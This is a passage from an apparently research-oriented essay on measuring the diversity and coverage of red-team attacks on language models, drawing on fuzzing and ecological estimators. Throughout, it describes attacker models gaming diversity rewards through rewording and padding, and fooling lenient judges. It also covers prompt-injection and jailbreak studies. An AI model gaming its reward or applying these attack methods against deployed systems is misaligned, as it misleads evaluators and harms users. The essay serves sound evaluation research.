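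AFL had found no crashes. Böhme defines an input's species by the path it takes through the program and whether it causes a crash, so any crash would have been a new species. The chance that the next input is a new species is therefore an upper limit on the chance that it causes a crash.

That reasoning doesn't apply directly to a set of successful attacks, because a familiar technique can expose a new defect. The authorship claim, for example, might do so when a tester first tries it in Welsh. Set A's 4% estimates the chance of a new technique, and estimating the chance of a new defect would require labelling the successes by defect.

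The same counts can also predict what further testing will find. For set A, a formula Böhme takes from ecology predicts about three new techniques in the next 100 successes. Ecologists usually advise against predicting beyond twice the original sample size.

Böhme tested the estimators by fuzzing six programs ten times each, for 100 hours a time. The estimated number of paths was within 10% of its final value after 12 hours for four of the programs and after 48 hours for the other two. That is encouraging, but the final value came from the same campaigns, and for one program, libxml2, the count was still climbing. After 48 hours, AFL had found about 6,700 of libxml2's paths, and the Chao1 estimate of the total was roughly 9,900. When Böhme let the campaigns run for 800 hours, they found an average of 10,846.

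Discovery can also seem to stop and then start again. One fuzzing campaign on the JPEG library appeared to level off at about 2,000 paths, then jumped to 2,500 after about 65 hours. Such jumps can happen when a fuzzer finds a "magic number", a value that an input must contain before much of the program will run. Böhme compares this to a survey of the world's rainforests that leaves out Madagascar, which has many species found nowhere else.

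An attacker that has written only in English could leave a similar gap. If the assistant applies its rule much less strictly in Welsh, dozens of techniques that failed in English might work in Welsh, and the English counts would not predict this.

### Attackers that learn

The Good–Turing argument requires the source to stay the same, but AFL changes as it runs. It keeps inputs that reach new code and modifies them to make new ones, so it becomes more likely to reach neighbouring code. Böhme calls this adaptive bias and argued in 2018 that it fades as discoveries slow down.

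In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found that estimators designed for fuzzers that don't learn substantially underestimate the risk when used with fuzzers that do. An engineer who relied on these estimators to decide when to stop might need to run the campaign orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of risk.

The estimates can also be too high. A single input may run thousands of pieces of code for the first time, and if a tester counts pieces of code as species, every one of them is a singleton. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) give an invented example in which 100 inputs leave 1,021 singletons, so f₁/n is 10.2, which is too large to be a probability. They instead count the inputs that contain at least one singleton. There are three, so the estimate is 3%. In tests on real programs without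 adaptation, this method reduced the median error to about a fifth.

Red-team attacks raise the same issue because many combine several techniques. Suppose one of 100 successful attacks combines three techniques that appear in none of the others. Counting techniques gives a 3% chance that the next successful attack will contain something new. The better estimate is 1%, because all three techniques came from a single attack.

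Correcting for adaptation has proved much harder. Lee and Böhme compared three estimators on eight programs with a fuzzer that learns. One gave estimates at least 100 times too low on every program, and typically more than 2,000 times too low. The other two, including their own, were typically about 70 and 30 times too high. An overestimate is safer for someone deciding when to stop, but errors this large make the estimates little help in choosing between stopping today and stopping next month.

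One proposed rule is to wait until the number of singletons has fallen to the number of species seen twice before trusting estimates of total richness. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan to test this rule. The researchers will compare fuzzers that learn with fuzzers that don't, and try the estimators on artificial programs in which the amount of reachable code is known. The published plan has no results yet. Set A has four singletons and no species seen twice, so it would be far from meeting the rule.

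An attacker under training can change faster than a fuzzer, and the changes don't always lead to new discoveries. Tava's first attacker, for example, came to rely mostly on hypothetical framing. In a run like that, singletons can become scarce because the attacker has stopped trying other things. The estimated coverage will then rise even though the target is just as vulnerable. If the target also trains against the attacks, as Tava's did, the set mixes successes against several versions of the target.

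The simplest remedy is to stop training both models and collect a new set of successful attacks for the estimate, so that all of them come from a fixed source. The estimate then describes the attacker in its final state, and the new set may not include techniques that the attacker used early in training and later abandoned.

### Runs, duplicates and wrong labels

Draws may not be independent even when the models are frozen, because many attackers find something that works and then rework it repeatedly. Set B could have come from four runs, each of which found one technique and produced 25 versions of it. No technique would be a singleton, so the estimated coverage would be 100%. But if the tester counts each run as one draw, all four draws are singletons, and the estimated chance that the next run finds a new technique is 100%.

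Four runs are too few to support that number either, but the run is the right unit if successes within a run depend on each other. Ecologists do something similar when they record which species turn up in each trap instead of counting every insect. A tester could run an attacker from scratch 50 times, note which techniques succeeded in each run, and divide the number of runs containing a singleton by 50.

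Removing duplicates causes the opposite problem. If a tester keeps only one example of each technique, set A becomes five singletons and set B becomes four, and both have an estimated coverage of zero. Many published test sets have been filtered in a similar way. For instance, ASPIRE's list of 96 unique vulnerabilities leaves out repeats, so it can't support a Good–Turing estimate, but the log of all successful tests might. Quotas also interfere with the estimate. If a program requests the same number of attacks in each of ten styles, a style may succeed only once by chance, and a style that isn't on the list can't appear.

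The estimates are especially sensitive to labelling errors because they depend almost entirely on the rarest labels. Suppose all 100 successes in a set use role play, and a labeller mislabels four of them, picking at random from ten other categories. There is about an even chance that the four errors land in four different categories. The label counts would then match set A's exactly, and Chao1 would estimate 11 techniques when there is only one.

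Microbiologists have a similar problem when DNA sequencing errors look like new species. One remedy is to ignore the observed number of singletons and estimate the true number from species that occur two or more times. That can't work for set A, where nothing occurs two, three or four times. But reading four attacks takes only a few minutes, and a tester should do it before reporting the estimate.

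The opposite mistake is to give a new technique an old label, which hides a singleton and makes the set look more complete. Even people who agree on the facts may disagree about which attacks are the same. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) argues that ecologists' methods don't work for fuzzing because of this ambiguity and the lack of independence. It concludes that fuzzing gives little or no evidence about how many vulnerabilities remain.

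That seems too pessimistic for a tester who can freeze the attacker, repeat the runs and check the labels by hand. It is fair for someone applying Chao1 to a test set downloaded from the internet, because they usually can't tell how the attacker changed or what was filtered out.

### Whose next success?

Even with perfect data, the estimates describe only what the same attacker would find next. *Reachable Coverage*, by Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues, defines a fuzzer's reachable coverage as the number of code elements within its own search space, and another fuzzer may have a different search space. Suppose two attackers each produce a set like set B, but with no techniques in common. Each set has an estimated coverage of 100% and a Chao1 estimate of 4, but is missing all four of the other attacker's techniques.

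A tester who has several attackers can check for this by holding one back. If 30% of the held-out attacker's successes use techniques that the others never found, the others' coverage estimates are weak evidence about the target, even if they are all high.

Users are a different source again. Readers of detective novels seldom pretend to be the author, but many might ask the library assistant whether the butler is innocent, and its answer might reveal the culprit. An attacker that only tries elaborate tricks could reach 100% coverage without ever asking that question. A technique that accounts for most of an attacker's successes might also never occur in a real conversation.

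Böhme notes that the estimates do apply to users if the tester draws inputs in the proportions that users send them. Li and colleagues apply similar reasoning to testing AI systems before release, with a bound on failures of a kind not yet seen. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) adapts Good–Turing estimation to machine-learning systems in use, with sensing devices as its example. It extends the idea from situations that never occur in the data to those that occur too rarely for the system to handle reliably. To make such an estimate for the library assistant, a tester would sample real conversations, mark the ones that reveal a culprit, and count the kinds of failure that occur only once. If 10,000 conversations contained three such kinds, the chance that the next conversation would reveal the culprit in a new way would be about 3 in 10,000. At 100,000 conversations a day, the assistant would at first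 reveal the culprit in a new way about 30 times a day.

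## How scores rise without new failures being found

A diversity score can rise because training rewarded the attacker for raising it. It can also rise because of what an author counted, deleted or relabelled after the attacks, often for innocent reasons. Preventing the first problem requires changing the attacker's reward or how testers measure the result. Preventing the second mostly requires making those choices in advance and publishing more of the data.

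### Attackers that learn to raise the score

The experiments by Beutel and colleagues date from December 2024 and used GPT-4 Turbo as the target, but they still give one of the clearest comparisons. In the half of the experiments that tried to get unsafe answers, each method made ten attempts at each of 654 goals it hadn't trained on. The experiments used OpenAI's moderation classifier to determine which attempts succeeded. The style score is the average embedding distance after removing the part of each embedding that reflects the goal.

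| Method | Average distance | Style score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting an untrained attacker | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% |
| Curiosity reward | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69% |
| Goal-specific rewards | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89% |
| The same, plus a reward for new attacks | 0.15 | 0.38 | 86% |
| The same, plus a reward for new styles | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% |

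The curiosity method rewards attacks for differing from recent ones in wording and in embedding. Its reward includes cosine distance, the same quantity reported in the table. It scored four times as high as plain reinforcement learning on this measure, yet Beutel and colleagues found its attacks "fairly uniform to the human eye". The fourfold rise is also less impressive when compared with the untrained attacker, whose attempts at hundreds of different goals were only 0.24 apart.

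The last two attackers each did best on the measure their training rewarded. The gap in average distance is tiny, but the style-trained attacker leads clearly on style. Beutel and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign that the method works as intended, and they report both measures. An author who reported only one could have made either attacker look better by choosing the measure.

It's also unclear how much of the style score reflects technique. In the published prompt injections, the style-trained attacker's first and tenth attempts at a goal often make the same request, with a different tone or a slangy remark at the end.

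Beutel and colleagues introduced a length penalty to discourage padding. It multiplies the reward by a factor that falls from 1 for short attacks to about 0.5 for long ones, though some incentive to pad remains. An attack of average novelty has a diversity factor of 0.5, and the maximum is 1, so padding can at most double its reward, and the full length penalty cancels that gain. But an attack that closely resembles earlier ones might have a diversity factor of 0.1. If padding raised that to 0.9, the attack would earn about 4.5 times as much even after the full length penalty.

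Assigning varied goals can similarly inflate a category count. Plain reinforcement learning produced at least one apparent success for every goal within ten attempts, so a count by assigned goal would show 100% coverage. But its attacks were almost identical, and when a grader checked whether the target had done what the goal described, the success rate was zero. On the same check, attackers rewarded for new attacks or styles reached 3%, and the one with only goal-specific rewards reached 15%. The attackers had mostly learned to trigger the moderation classifier.

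In *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) found that surface edits raised several diversity rewards without changing the underlying strategy.

### Failed attempts and false successes

The untrained attacker has the highest average distance in the table, but about 99% of the attacks behind that score failed (it succeeded about 65 times in 6,540 attempts). Scoring only the successful attacks would fix this, but only if the judge is reliable.

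Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Security*, illustrate how badly a judge can do when real successes are rare. They became interested in this after a red-teaming program reported many successful attacks that were mostly refusals quoting the forbidden phrase. Let π be the share of attempts that really succeed, η the share of real successes that the judge accepts, and φ the share of failures that it accepts by mistake. Then

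share of accepted attempts that are genuine = πη ÷ (πη + (1 − π)φ)

Suppose that 5% of 1,000 attempts really succeed (π), and that the judge accepts 90% of the real successes (η) and 30% of the failures (φ). It then accepts 45 of the 50 real successes and 285 of the 950 failures, so only 45 of the 330 accepted attempts, or 14%, are real successes. These error rates are assumptions, though Noumi and colleagues consider them typical of simple pattern-matching judges.

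To see the effect on a diversity score, suppose the library tester sends 100 messages using each of ten techniques. Only claims of authorship work, and only half the time, so 50 of the 1,000 messages really succeed. With the same error rates, the judge accepts about 60 claims of authorship, 15 of them mistakenly, and about 30 messages using each of the other nine techniques, all mistakenly.

| What the tester scores | Techniques present | Hill number, order 1 |
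|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 attempts | 10 | 10 |
| The 330 that the judge accepts | 10 | 9.7 |
| About 67 that another judge also accepts | 9.6 on average | 4.8 |
| The 50 real successes | 1 | 1 |

With a judge this lenient, scoring the successes is almost the same as scoring the attempts.

The other judge in the table is the remedy that Noumi and colleagues suggest. It checks only the 330 accepted attempts, and it accepts 85% of the real successes and 10% of the failures. This raises the share of accepted attempts that are real successes from 14% to 57%. But the number of techniques hardly falls, because a technique still counts if the judge wrongly accepts just one failed attempt that used it. A tester who reports richness or taxonomy coverage should therefore confirm by hand at least one success for every technique, which in this example means reading at most 67 messages.

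The extra judge requires 330 more calls and wrongly rejects about seven real successes. If it repeats the original judge's mistakes, it removes no false successes, so Noumi and colleagues recommend a model from another provider or a rule that checks different evidence. A trained attacker makes the problem worse because it may learn which texts fool the judge, a risk Beutel and colleagues acknowledge in their own work.

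Judging can also hide failures. Some programs record an attempt as unsuccessful when the judge couldn't assess it, for example because a provider blocked the response. Noumi and colleagues argue that real successes are especially likely to go unassessed, and recommend reporting unassessed attempts separately. Otherwise, a technique that usually triggers a block could disappear from the results.

### Deleting repeats, splitting categories and choosing an encoder

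In set A, 96 successful attacks share a technique. Deleting 95 of them leaves five attacks that all use different techniques. This raises the order-1 Hill number from 1.25 to 5 and the average embedding distance from 0.08 to 1. Set A now scores higher than set B, whose Hill number is 4 with or without its repeats, although nobody has found a new failure.

Deleting repeats often makes sense for a developer who has to fix the failures. But the filtered set's score isn't comparable with an unfiltered set's, and it doesn't describe how the attacker behaves. Publishing the counts from before and after filtering takes almost no effort and lets readers calculate both scores.

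Splitting a category can have an even larger effect. Suppose the tester sorts set A's 96 claims of authorship into eight groups of 12 by the novel's subgenre, such as locked-room mystery or police procedural. The set now has 12 categories and an order-1 Hill number of 9.2. The new categories describe the novels instead of the techniques, but a reader who saw only the score wouldn't know that. With a similarity of 0.9 between the groups, Leinster and Cobbold's formula gives the set only 1.37.

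Choosing an encoder after seeing the scores can reverse a ranking. In the earlier example with goals and techniques at right angles, attacks that shared a technique were 0.64 apart and those that shared a goal were 0.36 apart. With that encoder, making the same claim about 100 novels scores higher than using many techniques on one novel. An encoder that gave technique more weight could reverse that order. Both encoders are defensible, so an author who tried both could honestly report whichever favoured the new method. Naming the encoder in advance prevents this, and reporting every encoder tried is nearly as good.

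### Cheap ways to raise each kind of score

| Score | Cheap way to raise it | What blocks this | What that costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap, as 1 − self-BLEU | Reword the same attack | Merging paraphrases before scoring | Reading time, or a model that makes its own mistakes |
| Average embedding distance | Change the topic or add unrelated text | Goal masking and length matching | Fewer comparable attacks, and some loss of technique |
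| Category counts | Split categories or use a lenient judge | A fixed list and confirmed successes | Manual checks, and a list that may not fit new attacks |
| Entropy and Hill numbers above order 0 | Delete repeats of common techniques | Publishing the unfiltered counts | Almost nothing |
| Leinster–Cobbold and Vendi scores | Choose a stricter similarity function | Fixing the function in advance | A choice that may suit later attacks badly |
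| Estimated sample coverage | Repeat attacks that already work | Fresh, independent runs of a frozen attacker | The computing time for those runs |

Vendi scores of order 1 or lower also need subsets of equal size. Estimated sample coverage can rise even when the attacker has become no more thorough. Adding 300 more claims of authorship to set A raises it from 96% to 99%, because the four techniques seen once now account for four of 400 successes rather than four of 100.

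### What the main remedies can and can't do

Length matching can change a conclusion about diversity. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* reports that, after eight rounds of training, the third attacker kept 79% of its original embedding spread without length matching and 99% with it, so length could account for nearly all of the apparent loss.

After 12 rounds, all three attackers had lost some spread even with matching. But every matched confidence interval extended above the threshold of 0.75, so none of the runs would have met the criterion for reduced diversity on the matched figures. Tava added the matching after designing the experiment, disclosed this, and based the verdict on the original measure. That's a good way to handle a late analysis, but the matched results make me trust the finding of reduced diversity somewhat less.

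Matching requires attacks of similar length in both sets, and two of Tava's runs ended with few short attacks left to match. A length limit for every attacker would avoid this but exclude techniques that need a long set-up.

Masking the goal keeps an attacker from raising the diversity score by changing the subject, but the attacker can still raise it by changing the tone, as the slangy prompt injections suggest. Masking can also remove evidence of the attack technique, so it's worth reporting scores with and without it.

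Blind labelling is a better way to count techniques. The labeller sees only the attack, not the method that produced it or the goal the attacker was given, so neither can influence the label. The main drawback is time. At two minutes per attack, labelling 500 attacks from each of two methods takes about 33 hours, and having a second person label them independently doubles that. A language model is much faster, but an attacker trained on its labels may learn to exploit its mistakes.

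Keeping one diversity measure out of training sometimes reveals that an attacker has only learned to raise its score. When Wen and colleagues rewarded an attacker for low word overlap, its average BLEU similarity fell from 0.56 to 0.02, but its embedding similarity, which was not used in training, rose from 0.65 to 0.72. That rise is a reason to doubt that the attacks became more diverse.

The same check failed for an attacker rewarded for embedding distance. A language model not used in its training rated the attacks' similarity at 0.01, compared with 0.96 for an attacker with no diversity reward. By that measure the attacks were almost completely different, but reading them showed that they used the same strategy. A held-out measure is useful only if it responds to something other than what the attacker has learned to change. It also stops being held out once researchers use it to choose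 the best of many training runs.

Reading a random sample of the attacks is the easiest remedy and the one I'd be least willing to skip. Reading 30 might take half an hour, and if they all use one technique, that technique probably makes up at least 90% of the set.

A small sample is much less reliable for counting rare techniques. Thirty attacks drawn from set A would contain only 2.2 of its five techniques on average. Readers can also be biased. The remark that the curiosity attacks looked uniform, for example, was an informal judgement about a competing method. Such judgements would be more convincing if readers saw attacks from several methods mixed together, without knowing which method produced each one.

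### Rewarding new techniques instead of new wording

Recent work from AI companies emphasizes technique more, but mostly doesn't measure it directly. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacker that earns rewards for causing valid failures while several defender models train against it. A technique should stop earning rewards once the defenders learn to resist it, which OpenAI says forces the attacker to find "stronger and more diverse attacks". The page mentions no separate reward for diversity.

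This gives the attacker no diversity score to exploit, but it also gives readers little to check. The accompanying paper, *GPT-Red* (2026), bases its claim of strong diversity on "qualitative inspection". More convincing evidence is that an early version of the attacker found a new class of direct prompt injection. According to OpenAI, these attacks could succeed 95% of the time or more against GPT-5.1 and now succeed less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol.

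Updating the defender during training may only delay the attacker's loss of diversity. It did delay the loss in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), but the conditions in the experiment had converged by iteration 24. GPT-Red trained against a varied collection of defenders, which may help more than updating one.

In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft tried to preserve diversity by keeping the attacker's word choices unpredictable. One method helped slightly but was hard to tune. Another kept the word choices unpredictable, but the main strategy stayed the same. They conclude that the attacker probably needs "a signal defined in strategy rather than token space". They suggest rewarding strategies that differ from earlier ones, but didn't test this.

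University researchers have tested one. The system that He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, built for prompt injection has a language model describe how each successful attack redirected the target, leaving out details of the particular task. It embeds these descriptions instead of the attacks. From them it learns a set of recurring elements, called a dictionary, so that a combination of a few elements approximates each description. When a new attack succeeds, another language model rates how fully the closest elements explain it. Converting the rating to a number E between 0 and 1 gives the reward for novelty:

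reward = success × (1 − E)

Success is 1 or 0, so a failed attack gets no reward, however unusual it is. A reworded version of a familiar attack should have an E near 1 and get almost no reward. The system periodically rebuilds the dictionary but keeps the old entries, so the attacker can't get the reward again by returning to a technique it had abandoned.

The attacker can still earn full reward by repeating a new technique until the next rebuild. It could also gain reward if the language model described two wordings of one technique as working differently. The reward therefore moves part of the problem from the encoder to the model that writes the descriptions.

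He et al. checked how well each attacker's accumulated successes explained a separate collection of attacks. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, their attacker eventually scored about 0.60, compared with about 0.20 for Wen et al.'s method. This is encouraging, but the score isn't fully independent of the reward, because both come from the same kind of description and rating.

The score for a third attacker, PISmith, stayed flat or fell as its collection grew. A growing collection can't lose techniques, so the fall must come from the measurement. He et al. suggest that repeated strategies may dominate the dictionary the system builds, which would make the score sensitive to repetition as well as to the number of techniques.

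The method also takes a lot of computation. PISmith collected 7,132 successful attacks on Qwen3-4B. Describing and rating that many would take more than 14,000 calls to a language model, not counting the work of rebuilding the dictionary or having a person check descriptions.

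## Whether diversity scores track the failures a model has

He et al. checked PIPETTE with a score based on the same kind of description as its reward. Much of the evidence for diversity scores has this weakness, because it compares one measure of variety with another. Even ASPIRE's result of 81 unique vulnerabilities against 24 relies on ASPIRE's own categories. To find out whether a score tracks a model's failures, testers need evidence that doesn't come from diversity scores.

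Diversity scores can be checked against a list of known failures. The tester hides the list from several attackers, measures the share of it each attacker finds (its recall), and checks whether attackers with higher diversity scores also have higher recall. The scores can also be checked against an outcome that depends on having found the failures, such as how well a model resists new attacks after training on the adversarial test set.

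### Counting failures by their fixes

Measuring recall requires deciding when two successful attacks reveal the same failure. One proposal, which Li and colleagues also use in a definition, is to count them as one failure if a single fix stops both. By this standard, the library assistant's crossword, letter and translation count as one failure, because all three get past the same keyword rule. The authorship claim counts as two, because it needs one fix in English and another in Welsh. The five messages reveal three failures in total.

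This count depends on which fixes the tester allows. A filter that deletes every culprit's name from the assistant's replies would stop all five messages, so they would count as one failure, but readers could no longer ask about those characters. If each message got its own narrow patch instead, they would count as five. The fix for one attack may also stop a second, even though the fix for the second doesn't stop the first. A tester can handle both problems by agreeing on a list of acceptable fixes in advance and finding the smallest number of them that together stop every successful attack.

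When failures are counted by the fix that removes them, a broad fix can merge many into one. Damianakis and Psounis replayed 351 successful prompt injections, one per scenario, against the same model with each of three published defences around it. Only 2.6% to 8.3% of the injections worked again, depending on the defence, although the runs that produced them had covered 32 of the 34 techniques in the taxonomy. If one of these defences counts as a single fix, over nine-tenths of the successes are one failure. But the defences also cut the agent's performance on ordinary tasks by 18 to 32 percentage points, and the attacks were not adapted to them, so a developer could reasonably decide that none of them counts as a fix.

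Changes inside the model can have a similar effect. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, studied jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. They extracted a direction in the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) from one class of jailbreaks. Using that direction to counter these jailbreaks also weakened other classes with quite different meanings. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2025) traces adversarial attacks in general to one shared mechanism, the suppression of an internal feature linked to refusal.

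If a fix aimed at that mechanism stopped all the attacks, a taxonomy with dozens of jailbreak techniques might describe a single failure. In practice, such fixes weaken attacks more often than they stop them, so the tester also has to decide how far an attack's success rate must fall before the fix counts as having worked.

Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, tested the common-fix rule on image classifiers, where the only repair is more training. They clustered the misclassified images by visual features, correct label and the wrong label the network gave, and treated each cluster as one fault. Then they retrained the network on its original data plus 85% of one cluster, and tested it on the other 15% of that cluster.

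| Network | Accuracy on the rest of the same cluster | Accuracy on other clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 12-layer network | 67% | 28% |
| ResNet20 | 69% | 30% |

Accuracy on all these images was zero by definition before retraining. Images in one cluster seem to share a cause, since a fix for some of them usually works for the rest. But the clusters are not fully distinct, because the same fix also corrects more than a quarter of the failures outside the cluster. Some of that may be chance, because any retraining changes a few borderline answers. Retraining on the original data alone would show how many. The experiment covered only the ten largest clusters for each network, and small clusters may well be less coherent.

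### Technique counts and embeddings on the same attacks

No published comparison of prompt injection attackers groups the model's failures by the fix each one needs. The closest is by Damianakis and Psounis, who computed technique counts and embedding scores for the same successful attacks. They tested six adaptive attackers against an open model, Qwen3.6-35B, on the AgentDojo benchmark. Three of the attackers came from other groups, and three were versions of their own program, AutoPI.

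Damianakis and Psounis kept each attacker's first success in every scenario it broke. They then used three separate calls to Claude Opus 5.5 to label the techniques in each text, without showing the model which attacker wrote it or which technique the attacker had intended. They counted a label if it appeared in at least two of the three calls. For the embedding scores, a program first replaced the attack's goal and any names with placeholders. To keep the sets equal in size, they repeatedly drew 98 successes per attacker and averaged the results.

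| Attacker | Techniques | Mean distance | Vendi score, order 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPI, full search | 22.9 | 0.47 | 9.7 |
| AutoPI, one pass through the taxonomy | 21.3 | 0.43 | 6.7 |
| PIMiner | 20.4 | 0.45 | 9.7 |
| AutoDojo | 18.9 | 0.26 | 3.4 |
| Climbing the Hill | 16.5 | 0.32 | 5.9 |
| AutoPI, rewrites of one text | 14.9 | 0.41 | 8.0 |

Across the six attackers, technique count has a rank correlation of about 0.43 with Vendi score and about 0.71 with mean distance. Six attackers are too few to support a firm conclusion, because two unrelated rankings of six items would have a correlation of at least 0.43 about one time in five. Three of the six also share most of their code.

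The individual mismatches are more informative than the correlation. AutoDojo's successes show 18.9 techniques but have a Vendi score of only 3.4. Five techniques each appear in at least 76% of the successes, so AutoDojo apparently writes similar texts that each combine several techniques. The version of AutoPI that rewrites one text shows fewer techniques (14.9) but has a much higher Vendi score (8.0). In 99% of its successes, it keeps a technique from the original text, so much of the variety the encoder detects is probably in the wording around that technique.

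Copies cause another mismatch. All three versions of AutoPI begin each scenario with the same fixed text, which succeeds in 98 scenarios. After masking, those 98 successes are identical. The version that makes one pass through the taxonomy has only 230 successes, so a random sample of 98 of them contains about 42 copies. Copies lower the mean distance and Vendi score directly, but they lower a technique count only by taking the place of other texts.

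Damianakis and Psounis also compared the attackers on only the scenarios that the fixed text doesn't break, this time with 132 successes each. The two versions of AutoPI that work through the taxonomy led on all three measures in this subset. The full search had 26.0 techniques and a Vendi score of 14.9, compared with 20.8 and 10.1 for PIMiner. Much of the disagreement in the table may therefore come from how the measures treat repeats rather than from which attacker has more techniques.

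The scores also depend on the encoder. For the table, Damianakis and Psounis instructed the encoder to represent a text's rhetorical strategy instead of its topic. With a different encoder and no instruction, PIMiner had the highest Vendi score on all 98-success samples, at 13.9. The next three attackers, which included the one with the most techniques and the one with the fewest, scored between 10.6 and 11.8. But on the scenarios that the fixed text doesn't break, AutoPI's passes through the taxonomy scored highest with both encoders.

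On a smaller benchmark, IPI Arena, each sample contained only eight successes, and the rank correlation between technique count and Vendi score was −0.3 across five attackers. PIMiner used 16.9 techniques and AutoPI's full search used 8.8, but AutoPI had a slightly higher Vendi score (5.39 against 5.12). PIMiner's injections averaged 5.2 technique labels each, compared with 1.6 for AutoPI's. With so few texts, a technique count mostly measures how many techniques an attacker combines in each one.

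The technique labels come from three annotators that are all the same model, so their average agreement of 0.90, where 1 means identical labels, is better evidence of consistency than of accuracy. One of the authors settled 120 labels, across 64 texts, on which trial calls had disagreed. A single call matched the resulting reference fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.89 for techniques. (F1 combines the share of the call's labels that are correct with the share of correct labels it found.) But the author judged no other labels, so a mistake that all the trial calls made would have stayed in the reference. The provider's safety filter also blocked some calls, which removed about 10% of PIMiner's successes from the comparison and 5% of Climbing the Hill's.

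All three measures describe the text of the attacks, and attacks with very different texts can exploit the same defect. So even if the measures agreed perfectly, that wouldn't show that the test set covers the model's failures.

### Recall of known loopholes

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, scored a search against real failures. The search was for loopholes in regulations rather than defects in a model, but the design would suit red teaming well. They reconstructed 32 sets of real rules as they stood before the authorities closed known loopholes, and hid the later patches. A language model then proposed strategies for doing well under the old rules, without being told to look for loopholes. A strategy counts as a find if it exploits the weakness that a hidden patch closes. This criterion is close to the common-fix rule.

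Another model, Gemini-3-flash, matched strategies to patches. To check its results, two people independently judged 100 pairs of strategy and patch. They agreed on 83, and a third person settled the rest. Gemini's results agreed with the final human verdict on 93 pairs. It missed some matches and wrongly counted others, sometimes because a strategy merely did what the patch requires.

| Search method | Recall after one strategy | Final recall | Strategies that match a patch |
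|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 44% | 61% | 91% |
| One large batch of samples | 34% | 54% | 84% |
| Evolving the prompts | 43% | 53% | 79% |
| Repeated prompting | 32% | 43% | 79% |

After each round of reinforcement learning, Liu and colleagues turned the successful strategies into patches and added them to the rules, so the model couldn't earn a reward by repeating itself. This rewards strategies that need a new fix, rather than ones that differ in wording or embedding distance. Repeated prompting used the same growing list of patches but had the lowest recall of the four methods, lower than a single large batch with no patches. This suggests that forcing a search to find different strategies isn't enough unless it also gets better at finding ones that work.

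Recall against a list doesn't measure finds that aren't on it. After near-duplicates were removed, 12.8% of the strategies from reinforcement learning matched no known patch. Liu and colleagues count these as novel. Some may be real loopholes that nobody has closed, and others may work only in the simulation. Either kind would probably raise a diversity score. The model might also have read about some of the historical loopholes during training, which would raise recall without any skill at searching. The benchmark's other 40 environments have planted loopholes, half of them in invented worlds, so memory is a less likely explanation there.

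A benchmark like this could test a diversity score directly. A researcher would calculate the score for each search's strategies and check whether searches with higher scores closed more of the list. Four methods would again be too few, but they can be compared on each of the 32 sets of rules.

### Code coverage and software faults

Software engineers were debating whether such scores track failures long before anyone red-teamed a language model. Their usual proxy is code coverage, the share of a program's statements or branches that a set of tests runs. Like taxonomy coverage, it measures how much was tested, not whether the tests found any failures. The studies are old and concern ordinary programs, but they are still better designed than most in red teaming.

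Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, drew 31,000 random test suites from the existing tests of five large Java programs. They used a tool to plant faults in the programs by making one small change at a time, such as reversing a condition. Across suites of all sizes, the rank correlation between coverage and the share of planted faults caught was 0.79 to 0.95. But bigger suites both cover more code and catch more faults, so differences in size can produce such a correlation. Testers use rarefaction to correct for the same problem when they compare test sets of different sizes.

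When Inozemtseva and Holmes compared only suites with the same number of tests, the correlation between coverage and effectiveness always fell. It dropped from at least 0.80 to roughly zero for the program Joda Time, and from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, which is still useful, for Apache POI. Stricter kinds of coverage predicted effectiveness no better than statement coverage. Inozemtseva and Holmes conclude that low coverage can reveal code that needs more testing, but that high coverage doesn't show that a test suite is effective.

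Holmes later disputed this method with Chen, Gopinath and other colleagues in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (2020). They point out that coverage and size rise together, so fixing one necessarily weakens the apparent effect of the other. They also object that nobody builds a test suite by drawing a fixed number of tests at random.

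In studies of single faults, lopsided outcomes also limit how high a correlation can be. Of the 6,068 tests available for one real fault, 23 detect it. A random tenth of the tests misses all 23 with a probability of about 0.9²³, or 9%, so about 91% of such suites detect the fault. Even a perfect proxy could then reach a correlation of only about 0.56. With planted faults as the proxy, the observed correlation was 0.31, which looks weak on the usual scale but is more than half the maximum.

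Chen and colleagues instead compared ways of choosing tests. For each of 231 real faults, they went through the tests in random order and kept each one that added coverage. On average, the resulting suites were more likely to detect the fault than random suites of the same size. The advantage lasted only until the suite covered everything it could, after which coverage could not help choose among the remaining tests. Deleting tests that added no coverage also made the suites substantially worse at detecting faults.

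Both findings probably apply to technique lists. It seems sensible to start by choosing attacks that fill empty categories, but once every category is filled, the list no longer helps choose attacks. Keeping just one successful attack per technique could remove the only attack that exposes a particular defect.

In *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*, Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022) ran ten fuzzers on 24 programs for 23 hours and found a very strong correlation between the code a fuzzer covered and the bugs it found. But the two measures did not strongly agree on which fuzzer was best. A correlation can be high because both measures separate good fuzzers from bad ones, even if they rank the best few differently. Böhme and colleagues therefore recommend testing whether a proxy produces the same rankings as the measure it replaces. Diversity scores for red teaming should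 be tested the same way, since people mostly use them to choose between attackers.

### Neuron coverage and input diversity

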